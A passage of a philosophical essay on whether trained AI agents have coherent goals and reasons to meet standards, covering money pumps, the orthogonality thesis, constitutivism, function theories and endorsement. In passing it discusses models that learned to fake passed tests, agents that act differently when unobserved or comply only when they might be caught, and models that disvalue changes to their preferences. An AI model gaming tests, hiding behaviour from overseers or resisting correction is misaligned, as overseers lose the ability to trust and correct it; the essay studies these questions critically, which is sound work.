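The agent is back where it began, 3 points poorer, and the dealer can start again. Philosophers call this a money pump. It works because the agent's preferences run in a circle. No set of numbers could represent them, since that would require

$$U(A) > U(B) > U(C) > U(A).$$

An agent's preferences are coherent if they are complete and transitive. Completeness means that, for any two outcomes, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them. Transitivity means that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. When its preferences over a finite list of outcomes meet both conditions, one can give each outcome a number, its utility, so that the agent prefers the outcome with the higher number.

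An agent with circular preferences that wants to keep its points and considers one swap at a time does badly by its own standards, which seems a good enough reason to call its preferences defective. But the money pump doesn't prove that all circular preferences are irrational. An agent that foresaw all three offers could decline the first, and an agent that had no use for points would lose nothing it cared about.

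However, coherence puts almost no limit on what an agent wants. Suppose an agent in CoinRun could touch the coin, reach the end wall, or fall into a pit. If it is never indifferent between two outcomes, it can choose between the three pairs in $2^3 = 8$ ways. Two of these are circular. The other six are coherent, and each outcome comes first in two of them, so an agent that most wants to fall into a pit is as coherent as one that most wants the coin.

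The actual coin agent probably passes too, since it consistently chooses the right-hand end over the coin. Brown and Young's maze agents were also largely coherent, because a single score per object predicted most of their choices, regardless of what their trainers had wanted them to reach.

### Do language models have coherent preferences?

A language model might do worse on this test than a maze agent, because it learned from text by millions of people who disagree with each other. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models on 500 short descriptions of possible events, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. Each question gave the model two descriptions, and it had to answer "A" or "B" to indicate which state of the world it would prefer. The researchers usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the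 order of the options.

They then looked for utilities that would explain the answers. To allow for some inconsistency, they gave each outcome an average utility $m$ and a variance $v$. The probability that the model chooses outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

$$\Phi\left(\frac{m_1-m_2}{\sqrt{v_1+v_2}}\right),$$

where the function $\Phi$ uses the normal curve to turn the result into a probability. If $m_1$ is 1 higher than $m_2$ and both variances are 0.5, for example, the model should choose outcome 1 about 84% of the time.

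These utilities fitted larger models better. When the researchers picked three outcomes at random, the largest models' preferences formed a circle less than 1% of the time. A model that answered at random would produce a circle a quarter of the time, since two of the eight possible patterns are circles. The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting in a museum the model would save from a fire. The largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, which suggests that the utilities predict more than which letter a model picks in a multiple-choice question.

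Some of these orderly preferences were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Coherence gives no grounds for objecting to either preference. Mazeika and colleagues call such values morally concerning, and their remedy uses a different standard. They used another language model to simulate an assembly of American citizens, then trained a small model to give the answers the assembly preferred.

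Critics have questioned whether the study measured preferences. When GPT-4o had no clear favourite, it often chose "A" whichever outcome was listed first, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet strongly favoured "B". Mazeika and colleagues interpret this as a way of expressing indifference when the question doesn't allow it. They show that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit much better. This gives their interpretation some support, but averaging would remove a meaningless bias towards one letter just as well. One critic also reran the comparisons of lives with a reworded question and found much weaker preferences between nationalities and religions in GPT-4o.

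Newer models give equally coherent answers. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5.4-mini, on religions, animals, countries and policies. The utilities predicted 94.4% of held-out choices, but the paper reports a gap between them and the models' behaviour. If a model says it prefers one outcome to another but doesn't act differently to bring it about, its answers are weak evidence of a goal.

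Coherence may also depend on the kind of question. Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, asked models to estimate a person's preferences numerically. If a model estimates that someone would pay 30 dollars for a lamp and 20 for a kettle, it should also estimate that 10 dollars would make up for getting the kettle instead of the lamp. They conclude that no single utility function can faithfully summarise such answers. Their study concerns people's preferences rather than the models' own, so it doesn't contradict Mazeika and colleagues, but it shows that a model can fail a stricter test of consistency than ranking.

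### Almost any goal

Coherence allows an agent to want almost anything, and Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues against relying on high intelligence to make an agent's goals sensible. His orthogonality thesis is that an agent of almost any intelligence could, in principle, have almost any final goal, meaning a goal it pursues for its own sake. His examples include counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay and calculating the digits of pi forever.

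By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. He allows for some exceptions, since a very simple system might not have enough memory for a complicated goal, and an agent that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which agents are possible, and doesn't imply that it would be easy to give an agent any goal one likes.

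Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, goes further and calls the thesis false if taken literally. He excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals so complicated that the agent would need twenty years to check what they were. With those exclusions, he claims that highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal. His main argument is that denying this requires very strong claims. If no efficient agent could have a certain goal, then no pattern of reinforcement learning could ever produce an efficient agent with that goal, and a whole society with a million years and enormous resources would fail to design one.

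Armstrong's claim seems right for goals like counting sand. Someone who replies that real intelligence includes knowing what is worth doing is using the word differently. To refute Armstrong, they would have to show that an agent can't plan well without such knowledge, which is much harder to believe.

The orthogonality thesis is about which goals a capable agent could have. It doesn't imply that all goals are equally justified, and Bostrom takes care not to claim that they are. An excellent archer can hit whatever she aims at, so her skill doesn't determine her target, but it doesn't follow that every target is equally good. Likewise, an agent could become superb at crossing levels and still ignore the coin, which would leave open whether it ought to pursue the coin.

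Bostrom uses an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit to show the difference between intelligence and rationality. A man cares about his future pains and pleasures as most people do, except that he doesn't care what happens to him on any future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. His preferences can be coherent, and he may be brilliant at planning how to satisfy them. Parfit still thinks he is irrational, because nothing about Tuesdays justifies the exception. Bostrom takes no position on whether Parfit is right, because the man could be intelligent either way.

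If Parfit is right, rationality limits the content of goals as well as their form. It might then rule out wanting to touch the coin except on levels with a purple sky, since that exception is as arbitrary as the one for Tuesdays. This would improve on coherence as a standard, but it wouldn't help us choose between touching the coin and reaching the right-hand end, because neither goal contains an arbitrary exception.

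### Whether good reasoners would agree

Moral realists hold that some moral claims are true whatever anyone thinks or wants. Some of them expect capable agents to end up with similar goals, for much the same reason that mathematicians in different countries accept the same theorems. They think good reasoning tends to discover facts, so if there are facts about what is worth pursuing, a good enough reasoner will discover those too. An agent that had learned to value walls, for example, would eventually see that walls don't matter much. They also think a fully rational agent that understands such facts will want to act on them.

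The philosopher Michael Huemer argues that history supports this picture. Over the centuries, many societies have moved towards treating people as moral equals and rejecting needless violence, and he thinks the best explanation is that people are gradually recognising moral truths. But the trend might instead come from a shared biology that includes empathy and an increasingly shared culture. Progress is also hard to tell from mere change, because people judge the past by their present values. If loyalty to their own family and nation had grown stronger, they might well call that moral progress.

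Language models offer an apparent example of convergence. Mazeika and colleagues found that more capable models had more similar utilities, even when different companies had made them. The researchers suggest that this is largely because the models' training text overlaps. If so, the models' agreement is no better evidence of moral truth than that text is.

Bostrom's thesis could hold even if the realists were right about moral facts, because an agent might be an outstanding planner and still lack whatever capacity it needs to understand those facts fully. An agent that wants walls also has an instrumental reason to keep wanting them, since it will probably reach more of them if it still wants them next year. Bostrom thinks this applies to a wide range of final goals, although there are exceptions, such as an agent that wants to become more compassionate. Mazeika and colleagues report that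 larger models gave lower utilities to futures in which their strongest preferences had reversed, but they don't claim that the models actively resist such changes.

The argument for convergence doesn't apply to the coin agent, which can't consider whether walls matter. A language model can write competently about that question, so it at least has the concepts. Realists would still have to show that its conclusions could change what it pursues, because an agent can understand a value without pursuing it. For example, a con man may use his understanding of kindness to choose his victims.

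Alan Gewirth's *Reason and Morality* (1978) tries to justify moral rights without assuming any special moral motivation. Gewirth starts from the fact that an agent acts for purposes and so regards them as good. It can't achieve any purpose without some freedom and well-being, so it must regard these as necessary, and Gewirth argues that it must therefore claim a right to them. Since its only ground for this claim is that it is an agent, consistency requires it to grant the same right to every other agent. Armstrong mentions that the researcher Kornai has proposed this argument as a starting point for AI morality.

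The weakest step is from needing something to having a right to it. A burglar needs darkness, but he can want it very much without thinking that anyone owes it to him. Even if every step worked, the argument would show only that agents contradict themselves when they ignore others' rights, and an agent can contradict itself and carry on. The argument also doesn't apply to the coin agent, because pursuing something is different from regarding it as good.

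### Standards built into action

Gewirth's argument is a version of constitutivism, the view that standards can be derived from what it is to act, without relying on moral facts that exist apart from agents. Constitutivists often compare action to a game. Someone who is really playing chess is trying to win, so if she gives away her queen for nothing, she has made a mistake by a standard that comes with playing. They claim that acting also has an aim of its own, and that everyone who acts is subject to it.

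David Velleman and Christine Korsgaard disagree about what action aims at. Velleman thinks that people who act are trying to make sense to themselves, much as people who form beliefs are trying to get at the truth. Korsgaard thinks that acting means making yourself the author of what you do. In her view, a person who gives in to every impulse isn't really governing herself, so to act well she needs principles that she can endorse on reflection. Korsgaard argues that this need ultimately commits the person to something close to Kant's morality, including respect for other people. If Korsgaard is right, some goals are wrong for any agent, because nobody can fully be an agent while pursuing them.

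David Enoch raised a now famous objection to constitutivism in 2006. He imagined a "shmagent", which is like an agent but lacks the aim that supposedly makes something an agent. If a constitutivist tells the shmagent that it isn't really acting, it can agree and ask why it should care. To answer, the constitutivist seems to need a reason to be an agent rather than a shmagent, and the nature of agency can't supply that reason.

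Velleman and Luca Ferrero reply that agency isn't optional in the way chess is. A chess player can stop and ask whether to keep playing, but someone who asks whether to be an agent is already acting as one, because they are looking for a reason to do something. Enoch answers that being unable to leave a game doesn't give anyone a reason to play it well. For example, if kidnappers forced you to play chess for the rest of your life, you might still not think checkmate was important.

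The reply has some force for human beings, because the people who ask the question are already agents, but it has much less for machines. The coin agent is something like a real shmagent. It moves skilfully around obstacles towards a particular place without trying to make sense to itself or to become the author of what it does, and it never asks whether it should. The engineers who design a system stand outside its agency, so they can ask whether to build an agent or a shmagent without presupposing the answer.

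A standard based on a less demanding idea of agency, such as Butlin's, would apply to the coin agent, because that idea requires only the right kind of learning. But less demanding ideas of agency imply less about goals, and Butlin's conditions give no reason to say that the agent should pursue coins rather than walls.

Language models come closer to fitting the richer ideas, since they can describe themselves and give reasons for what they do. But Velleman's aim might not lead them to good goals. A model that thought of itself as a ruthless character would make sense to itself by acting ruthlessly. The cheating experiments by MacDiarmid and colleagues suggest that this could happen, since models that learned to cheat against people's wishes became worse in other ways too. A ruthless model would fail Korsgaard's standard, but only if her argument from self-government to morality succeeds,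 which many philosophers doubt.

### Machines that reason about their ends

One could also try to build agents that look for a standard, rather than show that every agent is already subject to one. Wright and Sparks (2023), in *Toward Substantive Models of Rational Agency in the Design of Autonomous AI*, argue that machines should reason about which ends to adopt as well as how to achieve them. In their view, a machine that pursues a pointless end cleverly isn't really intelligent. They welcome Russell's proposal that machines should try to work out what people want. But people sometimes want pointless or harmful things, so Wright and Sparks think a machine should be able to judge for itself which ends are good.

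That last claim seems to be mostly about the word "intelligent", since a machine that turned the world into paperclips would be just as dangerous if philosophers didn't call it intelligent. The proposal is more interesting as a goal for designers. It requires only that a machine respond appropriately to reasons for adopting one end over another. Wright and Sparks don't claim that machines can have the kind of freedom Kant thought morality requires.

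Present training methods don't obviously produce this. In *Metanormative Theory for RL-Based Moral Agents*, Knoks and Slavkovik (2026) ask what a reason could be in a reinforcement learning system. They find the obvious candidate, the reward signal, unsatisfactory. A positive reward would count as a reason for an action and a negative one as a reason against it, but there are usually several reasons on both sides, and they are of different kinds. Suppose you have promised to meet a friend for dinner, and on the way you see a child drowning. You should save the child, but the promise still explains why you owe your friend an apology. If a reward function gives 9 for saving the child and −1 for missing dinner, the system receives only the total, 8, which doesn't show that there was a promise.

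They also discuss a toy problem called Cake or Death, which David Abel and others used in an early paper. An agent doesn't know whether the ethical thing to do is to bake a cake for three people or to kill them. Baking is worth 1 if it is the ethical choice, and killing is worth 3 if that is. The agent can also ask a companion first. If both possibilities are equally likely, a wrong choice is worth 0 and asking is free, the three policies have these expected values:

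- bake at once: $0.5 \times 1 = 0.5$
- kill at once: $0.5 \times 3 = 1.5$
- ask, then do as the answer indicates: $0.5 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 3 = 2$

The rational policy is to ask and then, half the time, to kill three people. Knoks and Slavkovik point out that in those cases killing is the morally best action according to the set-up. The example may be partly a joke, but it shows that an agent's willingness to check helps little if what it checks against is wrong.

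Another proposal is for what its author calls a free agent. Such an agent starts with a model of the world and an initial way of valuing situations, which its designer chooses. It also learns mental actions, such as comparing memories or working through an argument, which can change what it values. People seem to do something similar when they lose their faith, or when a book persuades them to give up meat. The agent could therefore end up with better values than the ones its designer chose.

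The proposal explicitly depends on the agent's circumstances. In an environment so simple that reasoning brought no advantage, such an agent would never learn to reason and would keep its initial values. CoinRun may be such an environment. A language model has more to reason about, and one suggested experiment is to ask a model what training objective would make its successor more ethical, then train the successor on that objective. The proposal leaves it to experiment to determine how far agents with different starting points would end up agreeing.

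A deeper problem is how any agent could improve its final goals. *Machines learning values* (Petersen 2020) explains that learning requires a measure of error. If an agent revises a goal because the goal scores badly by some measure, doing well by that measure was its real final goal all along. AlphaZero, for example, learned to value its queen in chess because queens help to win games, but it will sacrifice its queen to win. Its goal of winning never changed. The free agent seems to face a dilemma. Either it revises its values by a fixed standard, which came from its designer, or it has no standard by which its revisions could count as improvements.

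Petersen responds that final goals can be vague. In *A Christmas Carol*, Scrooge gives up hoarding money and starts spreading good cheer. One could say that he always wanted to be happy and learned more about what happiness involves. Learning a final goal would then mean making it more specific, which an agent could do by looking for the version that fits best with its other goals and beliefs.

Petersen illustrates the difficulty with the case of Howard Raiffa, an expert on decision-making who had to choose between jobs at Harvard and Columbia. Petersen imagines that Raiffa scored them like this:

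| | Research | Comfort | Culture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvard | 7 | 8 | 4 |
| Columbia | 5 | 6 | 9 |

If Raiffa gives the three columns weights of 5, 3 and 2, Harvard scores 67 and Columbia 61. With weights of 3, 3 and 4, Columbia scores 69 and Harvard 61. Both choices are coherent, so something other than coherence has to determine the weights. Petersen suggests that we agonise over such decisions because one combination would be better for us, and that this better combination is what we mean by a vague goal like happiness.

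That may be true of people, but it depends on the agent already wanting several things that together point to something worthwhile. Petersen accepts that nobody can pursue only coherence. An agent has to start with some wants, perhaps for food or images of paperclips. An agent that started out liking walls could refine that into a more sophisticated liking for walls. Petersen also describes the risk of "thinkful wishing", in which an agent changes its goals to match what it is already getting. If a coin agent noticed that it wanted coins but always ended up at the wall, it could restore coherence by learning to find coins or by deciding that it had never really wanted them.

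### Acting well without a goal

All these views assume that a rational agent has goals, which The Gradient's 2026 essay *After Orthogonality* denies. According to the essay, rational people take part in practices, such as mathematics, friendship or art, which have their own standards for doing well. A good mathematician tries to do good mathematics, not to produce as many theorems as possible. Her work leads to more good mathematics because other people can build on it. The essay's formula for this is "promote x x-ingly". For example, someone who cares about kindness tries to make the world kinder by being kind.

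The essay gives a rough rule for choosing actions. An action $a$ gets one score for how kind it is and another for how much kindness one can expect to follow:

$$V(a) = f(\text{kindness of } a) + g(\text{expected later kindness given } a).$$

Both scores have upper limits, and the limit on $g$ is lower, so the agent makes small sacrifices for the future but refuses large ones. Suppose $f$ can be at most 10 and $g$ at most 3. A cruel act with $f = 1$ can't score more than 4, however much kindness it would eventually produce. A kind act with $f = 9$ and no later effects scores 9, but a slightly less kind act with $f = 8$ and $g = 2$ scores 10, so the agent would choose the second.

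This works only if being kind is usually a good way to spread kindness. The essay calls this the material efficacy condition, and argues that agents of this sort should be unusually stable when it holds. Training strengthens whatever succeeds, so when kind acts make other people kinder, the agent's own kindness grows too. If an agent pursued the same result by any available means, training would strengthen those means instead. The essay compares such an agent to a government that sets up a secret police to protect democracy and increases their funding whenever they report an enemy, until the police threaten democracy themselves.

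The argument depends a good deal on which practices are chosen. Cruelty can also be an effective way to spread cruelty, as many feuds show, so "promote x x-ingly" doesn't by itself distinguish the virtues from the vices. The essay admits that some opposites of excellence can spread themselves too. It also isn't clear where a practice ends. An AI mathematician might count opening a program as part of doing mathematics, and perhaps taking over the Earth's computers as well. The essay answers that agents should carry out every practice kindly, honestly and respectfully. This is sensible, but it assumes we already know that these are the right qualities.

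The coin agent barely participates in any practice. Training strengthened its habit of running right but gave it no idea of what it would mean to run right *well*. A language model that writes software is a better candidate for a participant, because it learned from the work of programmers, who argue about how to program properly. By the standards of their practice, faking a passed test is bad programming, even if the model received full reward for it. This verdict rests on what programmers have worked out together about good software, and it is more definite than any we could draw from coherence or the orthogonality thesis.

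## Whether such a standard gives the agent a reason

Suppose programmers are right that faking a passed test is bad programming. A language model that fakes one could agree and still ask why it should program well. Similarly, if some theory proved that the coin agent is supposed to get the coin, we could still ask whether that gives the agent a reason to get it, even though the agent can't ask this itself.

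### Etiquette, chess and morality

Kant distinguished two kinds of "ought". A hypothetical imperative tells people what to do to get something they want. If you advise a traveller to take a certain train home and then learn that he isn't going home, you withdraw the advice. A categorical imperative applies whatever people want. A man isn't morally free to break a promise just because keeping it would get him nothing. Many philosophers have thought that this gives morality a special authority.

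Philippa Foot, in *Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives*, replied that etiquette has the same feature. One of its rules is that an invitation written in the third person should be answered in the third person, and this applies even to someone who thinks the rule is nonsense. Similarly, a club secretary who tells a member not to bring ladies into the smoking room won't take it back on hearing that the member is resigning tomorrow and doesn't care what the club thinks of him. But we don't assume that such rules automatically give anyone a reason to act, so a rule can apply to people regardless of their desires without giving them a reason to follow it.

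Foot argued that morality is in the same position as etiquette. In her view, someone who sees no reason to obey moral rules can be "convicted of villainy but not of inconsistency", and he is irrational only if he defeats his own purposes. She suspected that talk of morality's "binding force" mostly reflects how strictly people teach it. People can feel bound without believing that any force or penalty is involved, just as they can feel as if they are falling without believing that they are moving. *Philippa Foot Morality as a System of Hypothetical Imperatives* (Women in Parenthesis, 2021) points out that Foot later rejected the comparison between morality and etiquette. But her observation about etiquette, the part of her argument that matters most for trained agents, doesn't depend on that comparison.

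Philosophers now usually distinguish formal from authoritative normativity. In *The Varieties of Normativity*, Baker calls any standard that one can meet or fall short of formally normative, including the rules of chess, ancient honour codes and the standards of beauty pageants. People can deliberately ignore such standards without making any sort of mistake. Ignoring an authoritative standard is a mistake, and the usual candidates for authoritative standards include morality, prudence and practical reason. Baker concedes that these descriptions evoke the contrast without defining it.

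He also argues that a standard doesn't become authoritative by having a particular structure. Chess forbids some moves, sets an aim, and makes patience a virtue in players. It also supplies reasons of a kind, since the fact that a queen is unprotected counts in favour of taking it. Likewise, if getting the coin is the standard for the coin agent, a coin on a ledge counts in favour of jumping. But the agent has a reason to jump only in the sense in which a burglar, judged as a burglar, has a reason to wear gloves.

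McPherson and Plunkett (2024) report that some philosophers deny there are any authoritatively normative facts, while others argue that we can't make sense of the idea. If either group is right, no standard could give the coin agent an authoritative reason, but people wouldn't have such reasons either.

### Spike proteins and contraception

The virus that causes COVID-19 uses a spike protein on its surface to enter human cells. According to the selected-effects theory, the protein's function is to get the virus into cells, because earlier versions that did this left more copies. A spike that can't attach to a cell is defective. But nobody thinks that the spike ought to perform its function, or that it's regrettable when a vaccine stops it. A virologist can say what the protein is supposed to do while working to prevent it.

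Humans, unlike proteins, want things, but an evolved function doesn't by itself give them a reason to fulfil it. Natural selection presumably favoured sexual desire because it led to children, and people who use contraception satisfy the desire while preventing that result. Some contraceptive pills stop the ovaries from performing one of their functions, releasing eggs. A couple who use contraception needn't have overlooked anything. If a biologist explained why their desires evolved, they would learn something about their ancestors, but they would have no more reason to have children than before.

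The same should be true of a trained agent. If a language model found out that its training had favoured whatever raised its score, it would know more about its origins, but this wouldn't give it a reason to raise its score. Many people will find it reassuring that a model which learned to cheat on its tests can't justify cheating by pointing out that training selected for it, but a model that learned to be honest can't justify honesty that way either.

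The comparison with natural selection is weaker in one respect. Trained agents usually have makers who wanted something from them, which might seem to give the agents a reason to provide it. Natural selection has no wishes, so it gives a couple no such reason to avoid contraception.

Suppose a couple have a daughter because they want someone to take over their bakery, and she becomes a vet instead. She may owe her parents some kindness about it, but she hasn't made a mistake, and their purpose in having her adds little to whatever reasons she already had to bake. This suggests that being made for a purpose isn't enough to give an agent a reason to pursue it. The point is even clearer when the author is wicked. A fraudster who trains a model to rob pensioners is as much its author as any other trainer would be, but that doesn't give the model a reason to rob them.

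An author's wishes can still point to reasons that exist independently of them. If a company wants a model to write working software because a hospital will use it to calculate doses, the patients' safety is a reason to write it properly, and would be just as strong a reason if the company had forgotten to mention it. An agreement might create a new reason, as when somebody accepts a job, but an agent can't have agreed to its own training beforehand, because it didn't exist yet.

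Unlike selection, which couldn't foresee contraception, an author can also foresee that an agent might come to want something that only usually accompanies the intended goal, and can change the training to prevent this. If an author made an agent really care about the intended goal, the agent would have at least as much reason to pursue it as people have to pursue the things they care about. But the agent would have that reason because it cared about the goal, not because the author intended it.

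### Whether functions are norms at all

So far we have assumed that a function sets at least a formal norm. Some philosophers doubt this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the warning, associated with Hume, against deriving prescriptive claims from descriptive ones. The claim that certain ancestors survived because their hearts pumped describes the past, and it isn't obvious how it could imply anything about what a heart today is supposed to do.

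Robert Cummins's theory of functions avoids the difficulty. His approach and Wright's have dominated the debate since the 1970s (Davies 2014, *Functions*). On Cummins's theory, a part's function is its contribution to some capacity of the larger system it belongs to. Pumping is a heart's function because it helps to explain how the body circulates blood. If a heart stops pumping, it no longer makes that contribution, and the theory doesn't require us to add that it should. An engineer could similarly say that one part of the coin agent's network helps it to clear pits, another keeps it moving right, and the two together explain why it runs past a coin on a ledge.

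The usual objection is that a theory of functions should allow for malfunction. Barandiaran (2025), in *Organizational accounts of malfunction*, calls malfunction a test-bed for the normative character of functions, because a theory must provide a non-arbitrary basis for judging that a trait is malfunctioning even though it still operates. The coin agent fits this description rather well, since it operates smoothly but ends up in the wrong place.

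Davies (2000), in *Malfunctions*, argues that historical theories can't pass this test at all, though they were supposed to pass it easily. Sullivan-Bissett (2016), in *Malfunction defended*, sets out Davies's argument using peppered moths. Selection favoured moths with wings of a particular colour, which raises the question of whether the resulting function belongs to every moth's wing colouring or only to the successful colour.

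- If it belongs to every moth's colouring, the theory assigns the function too widely, because it includes variants that selection didn't favour.
- If it belongs only to the successful colour, a moth with different wings isn't failing at anything, because its wings were never of the type that has the function.

By the same reasoning, a heart that can't pump doesn't belong to the type whose function is to pump, so it can't be malfunctioning. Sullivan-Bissett describes Davies's wider aim as removing norms from nature entirely.

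Sullivan-Bissett replies that Davies's argument covers fewer cases than he thinks. A heart that used to pump was once a member of the right type, and Davies gives no argument that it stops being a member when disease damages it. Most everyday malfunctions can therefore still count as malfunctions, but this reply doesn't cover congenital ones, such as a heart that could never pump. For those, she proposes a type broader than the successful variant but narrower than the whole range of variants. This type can include things that can't perform the function.

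The easy case of malfunction in a trained agent is a copy of a good network that lost an ability when its file was damaged. The coin agent is more like the congenital case, because it never had the ability to go for a misplaced coin. To call its behaviour a malfunction, a historical theorist has to place it in a type with agents that do better. But repeated training runs gave the same behaviour, so the agent was a normal example of its type. Grouping it with better agents would be natural if nine out of ten agents from the same training had gone for the coin.

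Sullivan-Bissett argues only that a historical theory can consistently allow for malfunction, and she seems to be right. She doesn't try to convince someone who thinks that nothing in nature ever malfunctions. But the dispute over malfunction can't determine whether the agent has a reason to get the coin. If Davies is right, there is no natural norm for the agent to fall short of. If he is wrong, there is one, but it is the kind that also applies to spike proteins, which don't have reasons to do anything.

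### What overseers can do with a thin standard

A standard for a learned agent can be useful even if it gives the agent no reason to meet it. A smoke alarm has no reasons for what it does, but people test smoke alarms to find out which ones to replace. The people who oversee an agent can likewise use a standard to identify which of its behaviours are failures that need correcting.

Suppose an engineer watches the coin agent on 100 levels. It gets the coin on 90 of them, falls into a pit on 4, and runs past a misplaced coin to the end wall on 6. If the agent is supposed to reach the right-hand end, it failed 4 times, and the obvious remedy is more practice at jumping. If it is supposed to get the coin, it failed 10 times, and better jumping would fix at most 4 of those. For the other 6, the engineer needs to change what the agent is aiming at, perhaps by moving the coin in some of its training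 levels. Without a standard, she can't tell which of the agent's behaviors to change.

The engineer also needs to know under what conditions the standard applies. Sullivan-Bissett quotes Carolyn Price's remark that a device may fail because it is defective or because its environment is unsuitable. A heart is supposed to pump only within a fairly narrow range of temperatures and oxygen levels, and a hammer dropped into a gearbox isn't failing to drive nails. If a bug sealed the coin inside a wall, the agent's failure to reach it would be a reason to repair the level. It is harder to say whether the standard applies when the coin is visible on a ledge. The engineer can settle this by deciding what she needs the agent to handle, even if its training never settled it.

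For this purpose, the standard doesn't have to give the agent a reason to follow it. The engineer wants coins, so she has a reason to care whether the agent meets the standard, just as people have reasons to look after their tools. If she lost interest in coins, the standard would still apply to the agent, but nobody would have much reason to use it.

This arrangement works as long as she can see and change what the agent does. A more capable agent might act for weeks where no one is checking, or work out which of its actions its overseers will notice. If such an agent did not care about the standard, the standard would affect its behaviour only when somebody enforced it. Its overseers would therefore have a strong interest in whether it accepted the standard as its own.

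### Values an agent would endorse

People sometimes give up a value when they discover where it came from. A man might notice that he looks down on manual work only because his father did, and decide that this is silly. He might also notice that he learned honesty from his father and, after thinking about it, want to stay honest. Many philosophers think this kind of reflection gives a value its authority, so that a value has authority for an agent if the agent would still accept it after examining it in the light of everything else the agent knows and cares about. Korsgaard's constitutivism is an ambitious version of this view, since she derives the need for such endorsement from what it is to act.

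This standard explains better than function does why an agent should care. The contraceptive couple can learn what their desires evolved for and not care, but they can't easily be indifferent to something they still value after thinking hard about it. The standard doesn't help with the coin agent, which can't examine anything. It also isn't clear that language models can examine their values in the relevant sense. They can discuss their values, but the experiments on their stated preferences found a gap between what they say they prefer and how they act.

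Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models nevertheless relies partly on this idea. The company hopes that Claude will hold the constitution's values as its own, not merely as constraints from outside. It wants Claude to examine these values and, ideally, find that it agrees with them.

The obvious objection is that this is circular, because the training that gave the model its values also shaped how it reflects on them. A company could train a model to love walls and also to say, after apparently careful thought, that loving walls is a fine way to live. The model would then endorse its goal, but its endorsement would itself be a result of the training it was supposed to justify.

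The objection is strongest against treating endorsement as evidence. Suppose the developers are 60% confident that their model has good values, and they ask it whether it endorses them. If training made the model 99% likely to say yes whether its values were good or bad, its answer should leave them at 60%. Suppose instead that a model with good values would say yes 95% of the time and one with bad values only 50% of the time. Their confidence after a yes should then be

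$$\frac{0.6 \times 0.95}{0.6 \times 0.95 + 0.4 \times 0.5} \approx 0.74.$$

A model's answer is informative only if a model with bad values would have been less likely to give it. Anthropic acknowledges in its constitution that training on the document shapes Claude's agreement with it, and that this agreement is therefore not strong evidence that the company has got things right.

One can also treat endorsement as what makes a value the agent's own, whether or not it shows that the value is good. On this view, a good reply to the charge of circularity is that upbringing shapes human endorsements in the same way. The man who decided to stay honest was judging honesty by other things he had learned from parents, teachers and friends. Nobody can stand outside all their values at once and choose which to keep. If having an outside cause made an endorsement worthless, every human endorsement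 would be worthless. The constitution similarly says that everyone's character comes from somewhere.

The reply shows that training doesn't automatically make endorsement worthless, but not that every kind of training is as benign as an ordinary childhood. Parents can't adjust a child's brain each time she gives the wrong answer to "Do you agree with us?", and she soon meets people who disagree with them. The worst kind of training might be closer to a childhood in a cult whose leaders hide other views and punish doubt. People who leave cults often feel that their earlier devotion wasn't really theirs. The worth of an endorsement seems to depend on whether the process left the person room to reach a different conclusion.

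Language models only partly pass that test. They learn from text by people who disagree about almost everything, so they know far more about rival values than a child in a cult does. But later training can reward one particular answer to a question about the model's own values, which leaves the model little room to give a different one. Developers who want a model's endorsement of its values to be informative have reason not to train directly on that endorsement, and to check whether the model would reject a value they had deliberately got wrong.

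If strict teaching can make people feel that they simply have to obey morality, as Foot suspected, strict training might lead a model to report that its values bind it, and the report wouldn't show that they do. Foot thought her suspicion was no threat to decency. A man who cares about other people's suffering has a reason to relieve it without any special "ought", because he wants to help them. A model that really cared about its users would likewise have reasons to help them, even if its reports about being bound were only a product of its training.

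### Agents that want to serve

If caring gives an agent reasons, developers might be able to give agents a reason to do what people want by making them care about doing it. Philosophers disagree about whether this would be acceptable if the agents had moral status, meaning that their interests mattered for their own sake.

In *Designing People to Serve*, Steve Petersen argues that it could be permissible to design people, artificial or organic, who naturally want to do tasks that the rest of us find unpleasant. Unlike a slave, who is forced to act against their will, a robot that loves doing laundry is doing what it wants. Its makers didn't brainwash it either, because there was no earlier person whose wishes they could override. Engineers gave it its love of laundry, but human tastes also have causes that nobody chose, and we don't usually think that evolution made people worse off by making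 them enjoy food.

Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza take a different view in *Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*. They worry especially about the temptation to create AI systems that deserve as much consideration as human beings and would cheerfully sacrifice themselves for their creators. They propose that such systems should have self-respect and be free to explore values other than the ones their makers gave them. In *Against Willing Servitude* (2025), Adam Bales argues that designing AIs with moral status to be willing servants would violate their autonomy.

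Petersen's side has the stronger argument about causes. If giving a robot a love of laundry is wrong, it can't be wrong merely because that love has a cause. His opponents can reply that the wrong depends on who chose the love and why. The makers of a willing servant choose its desires for their own convenience, whereas evolution didn't give people appetites for its own benefit. If the makers also leave the servant unable to question its desires, it can't find out whether the arrangement is bad for it.

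Both sides could agree, however, that the servant has a reason to serve. Suppose parents bring up their daughter to believe that her place is at home looking after her brothers. They may have wronged her, but if she loves her brothers, she still has a reason to cook for them when they are ill. In the same way, it might be wrong to create a willing servant even if the servant has good reason to do its work. The fact that an agent has a reason to comply doesn't show that its makers were entitled to give it that reason.

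Schwitzgebel and Garza propose giving agents the freedom to explore other values, but an agent with that freedom may decide that coins aren't worth fetching. If its makers rule this out in advance, its endorsement of the goal counts for much less. If they don't, they can't rely on it to fetch coins.

### Removing the option instead

*Norms at a Price* (Baum, Binkytė and Jahn, September 2026) argues that developers shouldn't demand internalised norms from such systems. One of its two objections is that nobody could check whether a system had met this demand. Training scores only behaviour that somebody observes, so it can't distinguish a model that always complies from one that complies only when it might get caught.

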